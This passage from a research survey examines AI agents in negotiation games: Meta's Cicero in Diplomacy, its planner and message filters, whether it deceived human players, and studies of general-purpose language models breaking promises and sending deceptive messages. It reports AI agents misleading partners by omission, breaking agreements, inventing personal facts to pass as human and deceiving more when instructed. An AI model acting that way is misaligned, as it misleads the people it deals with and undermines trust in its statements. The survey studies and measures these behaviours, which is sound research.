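5. Write. The language model generates candidate messages based on the intent.
6. Filter. The program discards messages that look like nonsense, contradict the intent or would damage Cicero's position.
7. Replan. Whenever Cicero sends or receives a message, the program recalculates its predictions and intents.
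8. Move. When the period ends, Cicero submits the orders in its latest plan.

Step 3 chooses the move with the highest value of

uᵢ(aᵢ, π₋ᵢ) + λ × log τᵢ(aᵢ)

where τᵢ(aᵢ) is the probability that a person in Cicero's position would play aᵢ after the same conversation, and λ is 0.003. This gives a rough measure of what an agreement is worth to Cicero. Suppose that after promising to leave England alone, people are 100 times as likely to keep the peace as to attack. The attack then has to raise Cicero's expected score by more than 0.003 × log 100, or about 1.4 percentage points. If people are only ten times as likely to keep the peace, half that gain is enough.

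DeepMind's Conditional Deviators broke contracts for any expected gain. Cicero has no rule against breaking a promise, but it needs a somewhat larger expected gain to do so. How much larger depends on how reliably people in its training data kept such promises.

Cicero bases its messages on the moves it plans, which makes them more honest but can also reveal an attack to its victim. One of its filters therefore estimates how each candidate message would change the other players' moves, and blocks messages that would make Cicero's plan less valuable. Expert players preferred the accepted messages to the blocked ones 62% of the time, only modestly better than chance. Whether Cicero's messages are honest is a separate dispute.

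The other filters also made mistakes. A group of 16 classifiers caught 83% of nonsensical messages in a test of 362 examples. In another test, the filter for messages that contradict the intent caught 65% of them and removed 24% of all messages.

### A truce with England

An example from the *Science* article shows how another player's replies change Cicero's plan. Cicero plays France and is fighting England, though both would gain by stopping. Cicero offers to end the fight so that England can concentrate on Russia and France on Italy. The researchers compared its reactions to three possible replies.

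| England's reply | Cicero's reaction |
|---|---|
| Agrees to leave the English Channel if the French fleet returns to the North Atlantic | Predicts with 85% probability that England will withdraw to the North Sea, sends its fleet back and starts moving its armies away from the coast |
| Refuses, saying that it can't trust France after fighting all game | Predicts with about 90% probability that England will attack, attacks Edinburgh and keeps its armies on the coast |
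| Agrees to leave the Channel, but only if France also moves its units out of Kiel and Holland | Sends its fleet back, but stays in Kiel and Holland and keeps its armies on the coast |

The board is the same in all three cases. England's reply changes the anchor policies, which changes the predicted English moves and then Cicero's best response to them.

The third reply shows why the planner doesn't just follow the conversation. People may well accept such an offer, so an agent that only imitated them might give up both provinces. The planner rejects that move because it would make France too vulnerable. It estimates what England will do from what people do after such messages and from what England would gain. It doesn't have to determine whether England is lying, and Bakhtin and colleagues gave Cicero no separate lie detector for use during play.

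Cicero's memory of past betrayals is also indirect. DeepMind's Baseline Negotiators ignored them, and its Sanctioning Agents punished them for the rest of the game. Cicero's imitation network takes in the conversation and recent orders, so a broken promise can lead it to predict more hostility. But the planner considers the effect of messages only on the current turn, so it can't calculate that a small concession now might win an ally for the next five years of the game.

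### Forty games against people

Cicero played 40 games in an online league on webDiplomacy.net between 19 August and 13 October 2022. The league allowed five minutes of negotiation per turn, so a game took no more than two hours. Cicero sent 5,277 messages, about 132 per game. Including the messages it received, the average was 292 per game.

Cicero's mean score was 25.8%, and its 82 opponents averaged 12.4%. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game, and second among the 19 who played at least five. It also won an eight-game tournament with 21 participants that was part of the league.

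Bakhtin and colleagues correctly describe Cicero's score as more than double its opponents' average, but that average isn't separate evidence. Cicero took 25.8% of the points, so the other six players had to average 12.4%. Its score was about 1.8 times the 14.3% that an equal player would get. With 40 games, the standard error is probably at least 4 percentage points, as it was for Diplodocus with 50. That is small enough to show that Cicero was better than the average participant, but too large to rank it precisely among the best.

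The website told users that it had taken part in AI research, but players didn't know that a particular game included an AI agent until the study had ended. One player voiced a suspicion about one of Cicero's accounts after a game. Bakhtin and colleagues suspect that the short negotiation periods helped Cicero go undetected, since people in a hurry make mistakes too. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* reports on two dozen later games in which players noted whom they took for an AI. They could reliably identify Cicero, but it still won nearly every game.

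The score alone doesn't show how much of this success came from talking. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* tested this in 180 games among seven copies of Cicero, three of which could send messages. In some games those three used ordinary English, in others they sent only messages about moves, and in the rest they sent random messages from old games. The copies that sent messages about moves did best, but they gained only 0.2 supply centres over those that sent random ones, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to 0.9. By comparison, playing France instead of Russia added 2.8 centres.

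This suggests that Cicero's strength comes mostly from its planning. But copies of one program predict each other well, so they have less to gain from explaining their plans. Messages could matter more with people, who may attack a neighbour that never replies.

### Why the two sets of results can't be ranked

DeepMind's negotiators and Cicero approach the same problem in very different ways:

| | DeepMind's negotiators | Cicero |
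|---|---|---|
| Channel | Formal proposals for next turn's moves | Private messages in English |
| Training data | Moves from human games, then self-play | Moves and messages from human games, then self-play kept close to human play |
| Opponents | Other DeepMind agents | 82 people |
| How it values a deal | Simulates the turn with and without the contract, then applies the Nash bargaining solution | Doesn't value deals separately; picks the best moves given what others will probably do |
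| What a promise is | A list of permitted moves | A sentence based on the current plan, which may change |
| What restrains cheating | Binding rules at first, later refusal or punishment by victims | Messages based on planned moves, a small penalty for unusual moves and people's reactions |
| What the researchers measured | Win-rate ratios, mostly over 10,000 games per setting | Average score and rank over 40 games |

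DeepMind's negotiators won up to 2.49 times as often as silent agents, and Cicero scored about 2.1 times as much as its opponents. These ratios measure different things. DeepMind compared agents that used the same networks and search, so its ratio shows how much the ability to make contracts helped. Cicero's opponents differed from it in tactics, experience and speed as well as in how they negotiated, so its ratio reflects all of these differences. DeepMind's highest ratio also probably comes from games with six negotiators and one silent agent, whereas Cicero played alone against six people.

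Cicero and DeepMind's agents couldn't simply play each other either, because Cicero can't submit a formal contract and DeepMind's agents can't read messages. DeepMind's agents also rely on partners that value deals the same way they do, while Cicero relies on a large archive of human conversations. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) counts this need for human data and Cicero's specialised design as limitations of the approach.

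The closest thing to a shared test comes from no-press play. When Bakhtin and colleagues tested Diplodocus, they put DeepMind's FPPI-2 agent into a pool of programs that included their own agents. FPPI-2 scored 9%, SearchBot 7% and Diplodocus-Low 29%. These scores are weak evidence of who negotiates better, because none of these agents could send a message, and Diplodocus was two years newer and used an improved network.

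Some of the missing evidence would be fairly easy to collect. People could play against DeepMind's agents and choose contracts from a menu, which would show whether the agents' offers appeal to players other than copies of themselves. Cicero could play half of its games against people without sending messages, while its opponents still talked to each other. Comparing its scores in the two halves would show how much its messages helped.

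## Whether Cicero deceived its human partners, and how false offers can be detected

Meta presented Cicero as an unusually honest Diplomacy player. Bakhtin and colleagues write that they controlled its messages so that it would be "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners", and Meta AI's project website lists honesty among Cicero's strengths. But *AI deception*, a 2024 survey in *Patterns* by Park, Goldstein and colleagues, uses Cicero as an example of an AI system that deceives people.

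Meta's researchers asked whether a message matches Cicero's plans at the time it is sent, while Park and colleagues define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in others to achieve some outcome other than the truth. A message can match Cicero's plans and still leave the other player with a false belief.

### Four ways to mislead a partner

Suppose Cicero plays Italy and tells France that it will stay out of Marseilles. It could mislead France in several ways:

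- A lie: Cicero already plans to attack Marseilles when it sends the message.
- A changed plan: Cicero plans to stay out when it sends the message, then finds a better move and attacks without telling France.
- A misleading omission: Cicero stays out of Marseilles but doesn't mention that it has asked Germany to attack Burgundy.
- An invented personal fact: Cicero explains a late reply by claiming that it was having dinner.

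People usually call a statement a lie only if the speaker knows it is false. It is unclear what a program knows, but Cicero stores its plans, so anyone with access to its records can check whether a message contradicted the plan it was based on.

### How Meta built honesty in

Cicero writes each message from an intent. It learned to do so from human messages that another network had labelled with intents, and Bakhtin and colleagues tried to train that network only on truthful turns. To find the untruthful ones, they had a language model estimate how likely a player was to begin the next turn with an accusation such as "you lied to me last turn". The lie score of a turn was

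L = the highest value, over all pairs of players, of the sum of P(m | next position, this turn's conversation)

where the sum runs over a list of such accusations *m*. The researchers removed the 5% of turns with the highest scores. In a test on 194 messages, this raised the share of labels that matched the message from 93% to 97%.

The labelling network turned many lies into training examples of honest messages. Suppose a human playing Italy promised to stay out of Marseilles and then attacked it. The network received the conversation only up to the promise, so it would probably label the message with a plan to stay out. The language model then learned to associate such promises with plans to keep them.

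No part of Cicero's training rewarded it for a successful lie. Its language model learned only to imitate human messages, and the networks that learned by reinforcement never saw any messages. Any deception must therefore have come from what Cicero copied from people or from the way its parts work together during play. By contrast, many of the 26 accounts of unexpected AI behavior in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) involve a system that found a loophole in its reward.

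Cicero's language model sometimes wrote messages that contradicted Cicero's plan. This was a particular problem when Cicero planned to attack, because people who are about to attack seldom say so and the model had few honest examples to learn from. In 1,013 messages from an early version of Cicero, annotators found 20 contradictions, or about 2%. The filter for such messages caught 13 of them, so a little under 1% of the messages that passed it were still contradictions. In the situations that experts rated, the rate before filtering was higher, at about 7%.

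Andrew Goff, a Diplomacy expert on Meta's team, seems to have had such mistakes in mind when he wrote that Cicero only ever "lied" by accident. He was answering a question about lying in a public thread run by MetaAI_Official. One of Meta's own examples fits this description. Playing Austria, Cicero asked Italy to move an army to Venice, then told Italy that it didn't like the move. Italy had to remind Cicero that the move had been Cicero's idea.

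### What the plan doesn't cover

An intent lists only orders, and Cicero plans only those for the current turn. A network that imitates people fills in the orders for later turns. If Cicero promises to help France next year, the promise reflects what a human player might do then, and Cicero has no plan to keep or break it.

Cicero's plan also doesn't cover expressions of goodwill. Diplomacy experts wrote sample opening messages, and the program inserted two of them into the conversation history so that Cicero's first message would copy their style. In one, Austria tells Germany that it always likes to see Germany do well and offers to help in any way it can. Evaluators preferred the messages written with these samples in 73% of comparisons. The intent still controlled which moves Cicero discussed, but nothing checked whether its friendly tone matched its plans.

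Meta's researchers deliberately let Cicero withhold information. They compare announcing an attack to announcing "rock" before a game of rock-paper-scissors. A filter meant to protect Cicero's plans compared eight candidate messages. If their estimated effects differed enough, which happened about 15% of the time, Cicero discarded the three that were worst for its own plan and chose at random from the remaining messages that passed the other filters. Always sending the message with the best estimate would have put much more pressure on Cicero to manipulate the recipient. The researchers had it discard only the worst candidates, to prevent major blunders without restricting the conversation too much.

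A person planning an attack can avoid lying by saying nothing. Cicero often couldn't, because it tried to send every player at least one message at the start of each turn in the first two game years. The network that decided when to write also didn't take Cicero's intents into account, so Cicero could start a conversation with a player it was about to attack. The filter would then tend to remove the most revealing messages.

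Cicero invented personal facts because people in its training data talk about their lives, earlier games and problems with the website. The researchers blocked about 100 words and phrases, including "timezone" and "previous game". This list caught 10 messages in a sample of 1,330 unfiltered ones. It can't have caught every invented fact, since people can describe their lives in many other words. These claims are false and make Cicero seem human, but they are unrelated to its plans in the game.

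The researchers also did not tell players during the league games that Cicero was a program. They wanted to see whether Cicero could pass as a person, and they expected players to treat a known AI differently. In their earlier no-press experiments, some people had tried to identify the agent so they could attack it. After the study, the researchers asked players for consent before publishing any conversations.

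### The charges from the game records

Park and colleagues accuse Cicero of planning deceptions in advance, breaking agreements and telling outright falsehoods, according to a summary on PeerJ. Their 2023 preprint, *AI Deception*, calls Cicero "an expert liar". In a statement quoted in Live Science's *'Master of deception'*, Park said that Meta's AI had learned to be a master of deception.

Today in the Markets describes one of the paper's examples. Cicero, playing France, agreed with England that both would keep their units out of a demilitarised zone. It then suggested that Germany attack England. This didn't break the agreement, which restricted only France and England. But not telling England was a misleading omission, because England probably thought it had a friendlier neighbour than it did.

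Playing France, Cicero may propose that England withdraw and also that Germany attack England, without any plan to deceive England. It works out separately which suggestion to each player would help it most, and France benefits from both. If French units had then entered the zone Cicero had agreed to stay out of, its recorded intents would show whether it was lying when it agreed or changed its plan later.

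Park also says that Cicero systematically betrayed its allies once an alliance no longer helped it win. Most of these betrayals were probably changes of plan. Cicero keeps replanning until the turn ends, and has no rule requiring it to warn a partner when its plan changes. Each promise may have been sincere when Cicero made it, but a partner who didn't know how easily the plan could change would have trusted the promise too much.

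Cicero's planner considers the effect of messages only on the current turn, so it couldn't have planned to befriend someone for several turns and then attack. This counts against the most serious charge, that Cicero planned a fake alliance to trick a player. Meta's own publicity makes the charge sound plausible, because Meta AI (2022) announced that Cicero could work out that it would need a particular player later in the game and devise a strategy to win that person's favour.

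Cicero could, however, set a trap within a single turn. For example, if it plays Italy and plans to attack Marseilles, it assumes that attack will go ahead when it chooses a move to suggest to France. If France is reasonably likely to move its Marseilles army to Spain, that may be the French move with the highest value for Cicero. The language model then writes a message based on both moves, and the filter tends to discard versions that reveal the attack. This may leave a message that only recommends moving to Spain. The advice could be otherwise sound, but France would lose Marseilles by following it. This is an inference from Cicero's design, but it is enough to doubt that Cicero could deceive only by accident.

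Cicero's models can also produce false statements about the past. Gu, Wongkamjan and colleagues (2024) used them to advise human players in *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy*. In one game, Italy took Warsaw from Russia, and Russia asked why. The program suggested that Italy reply, "I thought you were lying". Gu and colleagues describe its suggestions as a way to deflect the question and feign ignorance. Cicero doesn't evaluate whether other players are lying, so this excuse had no basis in its calculations. A check against planned orders wouldn't catch this kind of false statement.

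Park and colleagues are right that messages based on real plans can still deceive, and Meta's description of Cicero as largely honest and helpful understates this. But "expert liar" implies that Cicero is skilled at lying, which its design gives little reason to expect. Goff's remark doesn't settle the matter either, since he was answering a question from the public, not addressing these examples.

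### Twenty-four games with people

*More Victories, Less Cooperation* reports figures for both Cicero and people from 24 games, each with two to four people and copies of Cicero in the other seats. The human players were told in advance that AI was taking part, had ten minutes per turn and earned at least $70 a game. Cicero sent 20,270 messages and people sent 7,395.

Cicero won 20 of the 24 games, but copies of Cicero had 99 of the 168 seats and would have won about 14 games if all players were equally good. The gap between Cicero and people was widest for Austria, where Cicero finished with an average of 7.9 supply centres and people with 1.0. As Italy, Cicero averaged 4.1 and people 3.9.

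To compare players' messages with their moves, the researchers trained a program to translate English into abstract meaning representation, a formal notation for who does what to whom. They used 8,878 human utterances from an earlier collection by Peskov and colleagues (2020), about half of which expressed no intention to make a move. The program looked for moves a player had promised or agreed to and checked whether they were among the player's final orders. If Germany agreed to move its fleet from the Skagerrak to Sweden but attacked Norway instead, the program counted this as a broken commitment.

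Measuring persuasion also required knowing what each player planned to do before negotiating. People entered their planned orders before each round of negotiation, and Cicero's intents served as its plan. The program counted an attempt at persuasion as successful if the player carried out a suggested move that wasn't in their original plan.

| Sender and recipient | Messages | Broken commitments | Rate | Success rate of persuasion attempts |
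|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person to person | 2,276 | 35 | 1.5% | 21.1% |
| Person to Cicero | 5,151 | 63 | 1.2% | 8.6% |
| Cicero to person | 6,960 | 53 | 0.8% | 10.9% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 13,319 | 77 | 0.6% | 7.0% |

By this measure, Cicero broke its word to people about half as often as people broke theirs to each other. These numbers include many errors. When experts checked 4,792 messages, they considered 28 to be lies. The program had flagged 39 messages, including 20 of those 28, so its precision (the share of flagged messages that the experts considered lies) was 51%, and its recall (the share of those lies that it flagged) was 71%.

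Some errors came from misreading conditions. Italy said it would retreat to Budapest if an enemy forced its unit out of Serbia, and the program counted this as a promise to move to Serbia. These errors probably don't explain why Cicero's rate is lower. If they are equally common in messages from people and from Cicero, they make up a larger share of Cicero's small total, and the real relative difference is larger than the table suggests.

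The measure is a poor guide to deception in the wider sense, though. It counts changed plans as broken commitments. In one game, for example, France told Germany that they could keep Burgundy clear, marked the message as truthful and then moved into Burgundy. The measure also misses misleading omissions and false offers of friendship, because these don't name a move. Cicero's honesty mechanism, like the measure, covers only orders, so the measure is most likely to miss the deception that the mechanism allows.

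### Who lied and who noticed

Players also marked their own messages as true, false or neutral. They marked 318 as lies, about 4.3% of what they sent. Of these, 273 went to Cicero and 45 to other people, or about 5.3% of the messages they sent to Cicero and 2.0% of those they sent to people. They therefore lied to Cicero more than twice as often. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* reports rates of 3.7% and 0.6%, which make the difference look sixfold, because it divides both counts by all the messages people sent. The researchers suggest that people may have lied more to Cicero because they believed it wouldn't hold a grudge.

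Players could also mark messages they received as suspected lies. They suspected 14.4% of Cicero's messages and 7.1% of other people's, although Cicero broke fewer commitments. In a survey with 42 responses, 45% agreed that the human players had communicated transparently, and 17% said the same of the AI players. Some of this distrust may come from Cicero's confused messages, which are hard to tell from dishonest ones. Players also became better at recognising Cicero as the game went on, and may have trusted it less once they recognised it.

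People were very bad at spotting each other's lies. They marked 162 human messages as suspicious, but only five of these were among the 45 that the senders had marked as lies. A random selection of 162 messages would have included about three of the 45.

It isn't clear which messages should count as lies. In a sample of 1,611 messages from four games, senders had marked 75 as lies and experts considered 16 to be lies, but they agreed on only three. Experts can miss a lie when it is a vague assurance, and they can count a broken promise as a lie even though the sender meant it at the time.

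### Why Cicero persuaded fewer people

Cicero and human players both tried to persuade others in about 8% of their messages, but people succeeded with other people about twice as often as Cicero did. Cicero's design may explain part of the difference. Cicero suggests moves that the other player already seems likely to make, and a suggestion doesn't count as persuasion if the player had already planned the move. Still, an agent exceptionally good at manipulating people should have changed their plans more often than Cicero did.

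The records of Cicero's 40 league games also suggest that talking helped it cooperate, though less than it helped people. Cicero took part in 2.6 coordinated support moves per game, in which one player supported a move that another player then made. It would have taken part in 2.1 if it had kept the orders it planned before each conversation. The people in the same games averaged 3.5.

Cicero was itself hard to persuade. Bakhtin and colleagues show why by sending a false message to a network that only imitates people. The network, playing England, gave a 94% probability to moving an army to Norway by sea. Russia then thanked England for agreeing to send the army to Belgium, although England had never agreed to this, and the probability of Belgium rose to 85%. Human players usually send such thanks after a real agreement, so the network treated the message as evidence of one. Cicero's planner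 also evaluates whether the move would be good for England, which protects it from this trick.

### Asking what the proposer would gain

This suggests a way to detect false offers without relying on their wording. *Should I Trust You?* (2025), a later paper by Wongkamjan and colleagues, calculates what the proposer would gain by breaking an offer after the other player accepted it. A Conditional Deviator makes a similar calculation before it cheats, but here the potential victim makes it before accepting.

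Suppose Italy makes one of two offers to France. In both, Italy promises to stay out of Marseilles. In the first, Italy also asks France to move its Marseilles army to Spain, while in the second the army can stay. The values are invented estimates of each player's chance of winning.

| | France moves to Spain | France stays in Marseilles |
|---|---|---|
| Italy's value if it keeps the deal | 0.17 | 0.17 |
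| Italy's value if it breaks the deal | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| Italy's gain from breaking it | 0.07 | −0.03 |
| France's value if Italy keeps the deal | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| France's value if Italy breaks the deal | 0.12 | 0.18 |

France has little reason to fear the second offer, because Italy would hurt itself by breaking it. The first is riskier, but France needn't refuse it. If France has a 0.18 chance of winning without a deal, and *p* is the probability that Italy will cheat, accepting is better when

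0.12p + 0.23(1 − p) > 0.18

which means that *p* must be below about 45%. The calculation tells France how much trust the offer requires, and France can then use Italy's past behaviour to judge whether that much is justified.

A large gain from cheating doesn't prove that Italy intends to cheat. An honest Italy might make the same offer because moving the French army to Spain helps both sides. The method also can't distinguish a lie from a plan that will change later, though France would need the same defence against both. It depends on good value estimates, and it can't assess a vague promise of friendship because the offer must be specific enough to translate into moves.

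Another problem for any detector is that lies are rare. Suppose 2% of messages are lies, the rate among messages people sent each other, and a detector catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of honest messages. Out of 10,000 messages, it would flag 180 lies and 490 honest messages, so only 27% of the flagged messages would be lies. A player who refused every flagged offer would turn down many good deals. Treating a flag as a reason to ask another question or keep an army at home would make more sense.

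### Taking advice from Cicero's models

Human players would have to decide when to rely on a detector like this, as with any other advice. Gu and colleagues studied how players treat advice by using Pholus, a program that shows a player the moves and messages Cicero would have chosen in their place. In 12 games with 41 players, they randomly gave each player move advice, message advice, both or neither on every turn. The players included veterans and people who had never played Diplomacy.

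| | Move advice accepted | Message advice accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | 32.6% of 872 | 6.3% of 1,413 |
| Veterans | 6.4% of 2,807 | 3.4% of 2,912 |

Players did best on turns with both move and message advice. Having no advice lowered a player's expected result slightly, by about 0.05 supply centres per turn. Message advice alone also lowered it, which fits the other evidence that Cicero is better at choosing moves than at talking. Novices usually lose centres and often leave the game early, but in four of the five games in which they received both kinds of advice, they finished with more centres than they started with.

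The acceptance rates understate how much players used the advice, since many wrote their own versions of a suggested message or copied only some of the suggested orders. At the start of a turn, novices' orders matched 80% of the suggested ones on average, and agreement had fallen 10% by the end of the turn. Gu and colleagues see this drop as evidence that novices didn't follow the advice blindly. But a novice who trusted the advice completely might also change some orders after negotiating with other players, so the drop is weak evidence of independent judgement.

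Players also had good reasons to ignore some of Pholus's suggestions. It sometimes recommended attacking a player its user wanted as an ally, probably because its advice reflected Cicero's aims more than the user's. The player controlling Italy, who had taken Warsaw, ignored suggestions to make excuses to Russia and asked Turkey for support instead. Turkey agreed, and Italy kept Warsaw.

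## How general-purpose language models keep and break promises

Meta's researchers trained Cicero on human Diplomacy games and gave it a separate planner for its moves. General-purpose language models, such as those behind chatbots, have neither this training nor a planner, but they can play press Diplomacy if a program describes the board to them in words and turns their replies into orders. *Democratizing Diplomacy* presents a program that does this for any language model and reports an experiment that used it to count how often four models broke their promises.

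### How a language model plays

On each turn, the program takes every model through these steps:

1. Read the board. The program lists all units and supply centres and the recent orders. It also describes the surroundings of each territory the model controls. If the model plays Italy and has an army in Venice, for example, the description mentions that an Austrian fleet in neighbouring Trieste could support or contest its moves.
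2. Negotiate. All the models write messages at the same time, either to one player or to everyone. In the main tests, they did this three times per turn.
3. Take notes. Each model summarises what it has agreed to, which moves it intends to make and whether it means to keep its agreements. It also rates every other power on a five-step scale from enemy to ally. The prompt warns that the full conversation won't be available when the model writes its orders, so it has to rely on these notes.
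4. Write orders. The program lists legal orders for the model's units, and the model chooses from them. If its reply is late, garbled or illegal, the program tries again and then makes the units hold.

The list in step 4 includes support for the model's own units but not for other players' units, so a model that has promised to support a neighbour must work out the correct order itself.

In the main test, each model played France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, a model with 24 billion parameters. Each model's score combined the years it survived, its supply centres and a bonus for winning early. OpenAI's o3 scored highest, at 41.2, followed by Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2 at 40.6. Google's small Gemma-3-12B scored lowest, at 29.4. The game engine rejected between 6% and 14% of the models' orders. The scores measure play against one fairly weak opponent, so they can't be compared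 with Cicero's results against people.

The prompt has a large effect on how a model plays. Mistral-Small, from the French company Mistral, initially ordered its units to hold 58.9% of the time. This fell to 24.1% after the researchers rewrote the prompt three times to demand more aggressive play. Devstral-Small won three of ten games as France with the standard prompt and nine of ten with the most aggressive one. Even the standard prompt tells models to expand aggressively, which may make them more likely to break promises.

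Guan, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Richelieu*, built a more elaborate agent around the language model. The agent, also called Richelieu, first assesses who its friends and enemies are and sets a goal for the turn, then looks up similar situations in a memory of past games. During negotiations, the model is prompted to judge whether the other player is lying and to decide whether to deceive that player. The agent also keeps a score of each player's honesty. Richelieu builds its memory by playing all seven powers itself, so it doesn't need data from human games.

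In games between copies of Richelieu and copies of Cicero, each Richelieu won about 6.8% of the time and each Cicero about 6.1%. Most games ended in draws, and a gap that small could be chance. The additions to GPT-4 clearly helped, raising its win rate against Cicero from 0.4% with none of them to 5.2% with all except self-play, and to 6.7% with self-play included. These tests didn't measure whether Richelieu kept its promises.

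### Counting broken promises

The promise experiment in *Democratizing Diplomacy* followed one power, France, in eight games for each of four models. Another language model, GPT-4o, read France's messages, picked out the promises and sorted them into four types. If it found several possible promises, the researchers used the one it was most confident about. A second copy of GPT-4o then compared the promise with France's next orders and decided whether France had kept it.

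The table shows the share of promises that the judge considered broken. The overall figures for Qwen3 and Mistral-Small are calculated from their rates for each type of promise and how often they made each type.

| Type of promise | Gemini-2.5-Flash | Qwen3 | Mistral-Small | Kimi-K2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence, such as a non-aggression pact | 18.9% | 34.1% | 28.7% | 49.3% |
| Neutrality, such as staying out of a war | 10.4% | 25.3% | 23.2% | 29.9% |
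| Offence, such as a joint attack | 59.8% | 62.3% | 78.1% | 61.6% |
| Support for another player's unit or position | 65.8% | 74.4% | 76.0% | 71.8% |
| All promises | 35.2% | about 44% | about 46% | 51.2% |

The researchers found no clear link between a model's size and how often it broke promises. Four models are too few to establish one, and Google hasn't published the size of Gemini-2.5-Flash, which had the lowest rate.

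Kimi-K2's high rate is partly due to the kinds of promises it made. Almost half were promises to attack someone, compared with a quarter of Gemini's, and all four models broke most of these. But with the same mix of promises, Gemini would still have broken only about 40% of them. Most of the remaining gap of 11 percentage points comes from promises of defence and neutrality, which Kimi-K2 broke far more often than Gemini did.

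*Democratizing Diplomacy* suggests that the models have some understanding of how promises limit their strategy, because they keep those that limit them little and break those that would limit them most. A simpler explanation is that a model can keep many promises of neutrality by doing nothing. If it ordered every unit to hold, it would keep nearly all of these but break nearly all its promises to attack or to support a move. Supporting a neighbour's move also requires an exact order that the program doesn't list. Many of the broken promises in the offence and support rows may therefore be mistakes, so the defence and neutrality rows are better evidence of betrayal.

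The models' diaries can help explain why they broke a promise. In one game, Kimi-K2, playing France, threatened Devstral-Small, playing Italy, with war unless it withdrew two armies. Italy complied, but France later invaded. In the diary entry quoted in the study, Kimi-K2 wrote that moving an army from Tuscany to Rome would disrupt Italy's southern holdings. The entry doesn't mention the agreement, so Kimi-K2 may have deliberately broken it or may have left it out of its planning.

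In another game, Kimi-K2 played Turkey and gave up Constantinople to o3's Russia for a ceasefire, although it could have defended itself. Russia then attacked Ankara. The researchers conclude that Kimi-K2 bullies weaker models and submits to stronger ones. They may be right, but the two examples also differ in Kimi-K2's position, since it was attacking as France and under attack as Turkey.

### What a judge model can get wrong

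A program can check a DeepMind contract by looking up whether the player's orders are on the list of permitted moves. A judge model has to decide whether a message contains a promise, what the promise covers and whether the orders break it. It can go wrong in several ways:

- It can mistake a suggestion for a promise. The judge's instructions count phrases such as "let's" and "we should" as implicit agreements, even though the other player may have rejected the idea.
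- It can overlook a condition. If France offers support only if Italy leaves Piedmont, France breaks no promise by withholding it when Italy stays. But the instructions ask the judge to decide from the actions of the player who made the promise, and those alone don't show whether Italy left.
- It can judge too early. The judge looks only at the next set of orders, so a promise to help next year may look broken this year.
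- It can treat a mistake as a betrayal. If France tries to give the promised support but writes an illegal order, its unit may hold instead, and the instructions count a failure to act as a breach.

The researchers tested the judge by running GPT-4o on 50 messages at three levels of randomness. The three versions agreed 84% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.5. Kappa measures how much better the agreement is than chance, where 0 means no better and 1 means perfect agreement. These figures imply that the versions would have agreed about 68% of the time by chance. The test measures consistency, not accuracy, because all three versions can misread a message in the same way. To measure accuracy, the researchers would have needed to compare the judge's decisions with those of Diplomacy experts, as *More Victories, Less Cooperation* did with its program.

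Of all the messages Cicero sent to people, 0.8% broke a commitment, but this figure can't be compared with the rates of 35% to 51% because most of those messages contained no promise.

A judge that looks for promises also misses deception that doesn't involve a promise. In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski and Weninger (2026) had copies of Llama 3.2 play 1,100 games of Among Us, in which hidden impostors try to avoid detection. The deceptive statements were mostly vague or evasive, with few outright lies, and they rarely helped the impostors win.

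### How newer models compare with people

*Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests newer models in a simpler game based on the board game Risk, because in Diplomacy skill at planning moves can matter more than skill at cooperating. Four players compete for 12 territories, and each has a secret objective. They can make private deals, but nothing enforces them. Players see only the territories they control or border, so they may miss some betrayals.

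Forty people played a total of 82 games, each against three language models. The researchers then had models play from the same starting positions without people.

| | People | Average of six models | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games won | 41.5% | 22.0% | 44.6% |
| Agreements kept | 65.4% | 70.2% | 77.7% |
| Negotiations with a deceptive message | Not measured | 20.2% | 31.2% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro kept more of its agreements than people did, but it sent deceptive messages in almost a third of its negotiations. In one game, a player hid from a partner that their objectives conflicted, which misled the partner without breaking any agreement. The researchers identified deception from the reasoning the models wrote while playing. They had no such record for people, and a model's written reasoning may not fully reflect what led to its message.

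Deception also helped the models win. When O'Neill and colleagues told an agent to deceive its opponents if necessary, its win rate rose from 22.2% to 32.7%. Its opponents weren't told to deceive, much like the Baseline Negotiators facing a deviator in DeepMind's experiments. An agent that couldn't negotiate won 12.3% of its games.

Models also write differently from people. Li, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, used eight categories to compare their messages:

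- discussing moves
- sharing information about other players
- giving reasons
- building rapport
- apologising
- paying compliments
- offering reassurance
- expressing personal thoughts

The researchers used a language model to label the messages from 4,000 human games on webDiplomacy for eight tactics. They chose this model after comparing several models' labels with those of three experts on 128 messages from another collection. The models agreed moderately well with the experts. All eight tactics correlated weakly and positively with gaining supply centres during a year, from 0.13 for personal thoughts to 0.24 for discussing moves. This doesn't show that the tactics helped, because players in a strong position may have more to discuss. When the researchers accounted for how much each player wrote, reassurance and sharing information were negatively associated with gaining centres.

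The researchers then took 1,000 negotiations from these games and had three models, with 8 to 24 billion parameters, reply in place of one player. The largest, Magistral, used the mix of tactics closest to people's. A model whose training focused on reasoning in maths and coding was the least similar. All three had trouble matching people's use of reassurance and personal thoughts. Further training on 18,420 messages from successful human players brought the models closer to people, especially in building rapport, giving compliments and apologising.

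None of the eight categories records whether a message is true, so a promise of support counts as discussing a move whether or not the player intends to keep it. The models also wrote single replies without playing the games, so the study can't show whether a more human style makes a model more reliable or just more convincing.

### Why talk without enforcement can still help

In DeepMind's experiments, unenforced promises gave a large advantage to agents that broke them. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) found that non-binding messages had a much better effect between language models. Pairs of models played ten rounds of a game in which each player chose between two actions, A and B. In half of the matches, each model wrote its partner one sentence before every round. The models could write anything, and neither saw the other's message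 until both had written one.

The researchers used four games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, A means cooperating, and the payoffs are the same as in the repeated version described earlier. Snowdrift is similar, but a player whose partner chooses B does better by choosing A. In Stag Hunt and Harmony, both players get the highest payoff, 5 points, if both choose A. The researchers described each game in six ways, such as a business matter or international relations, and ran 100 matches for every combination of model, game and description, both with and without messages.

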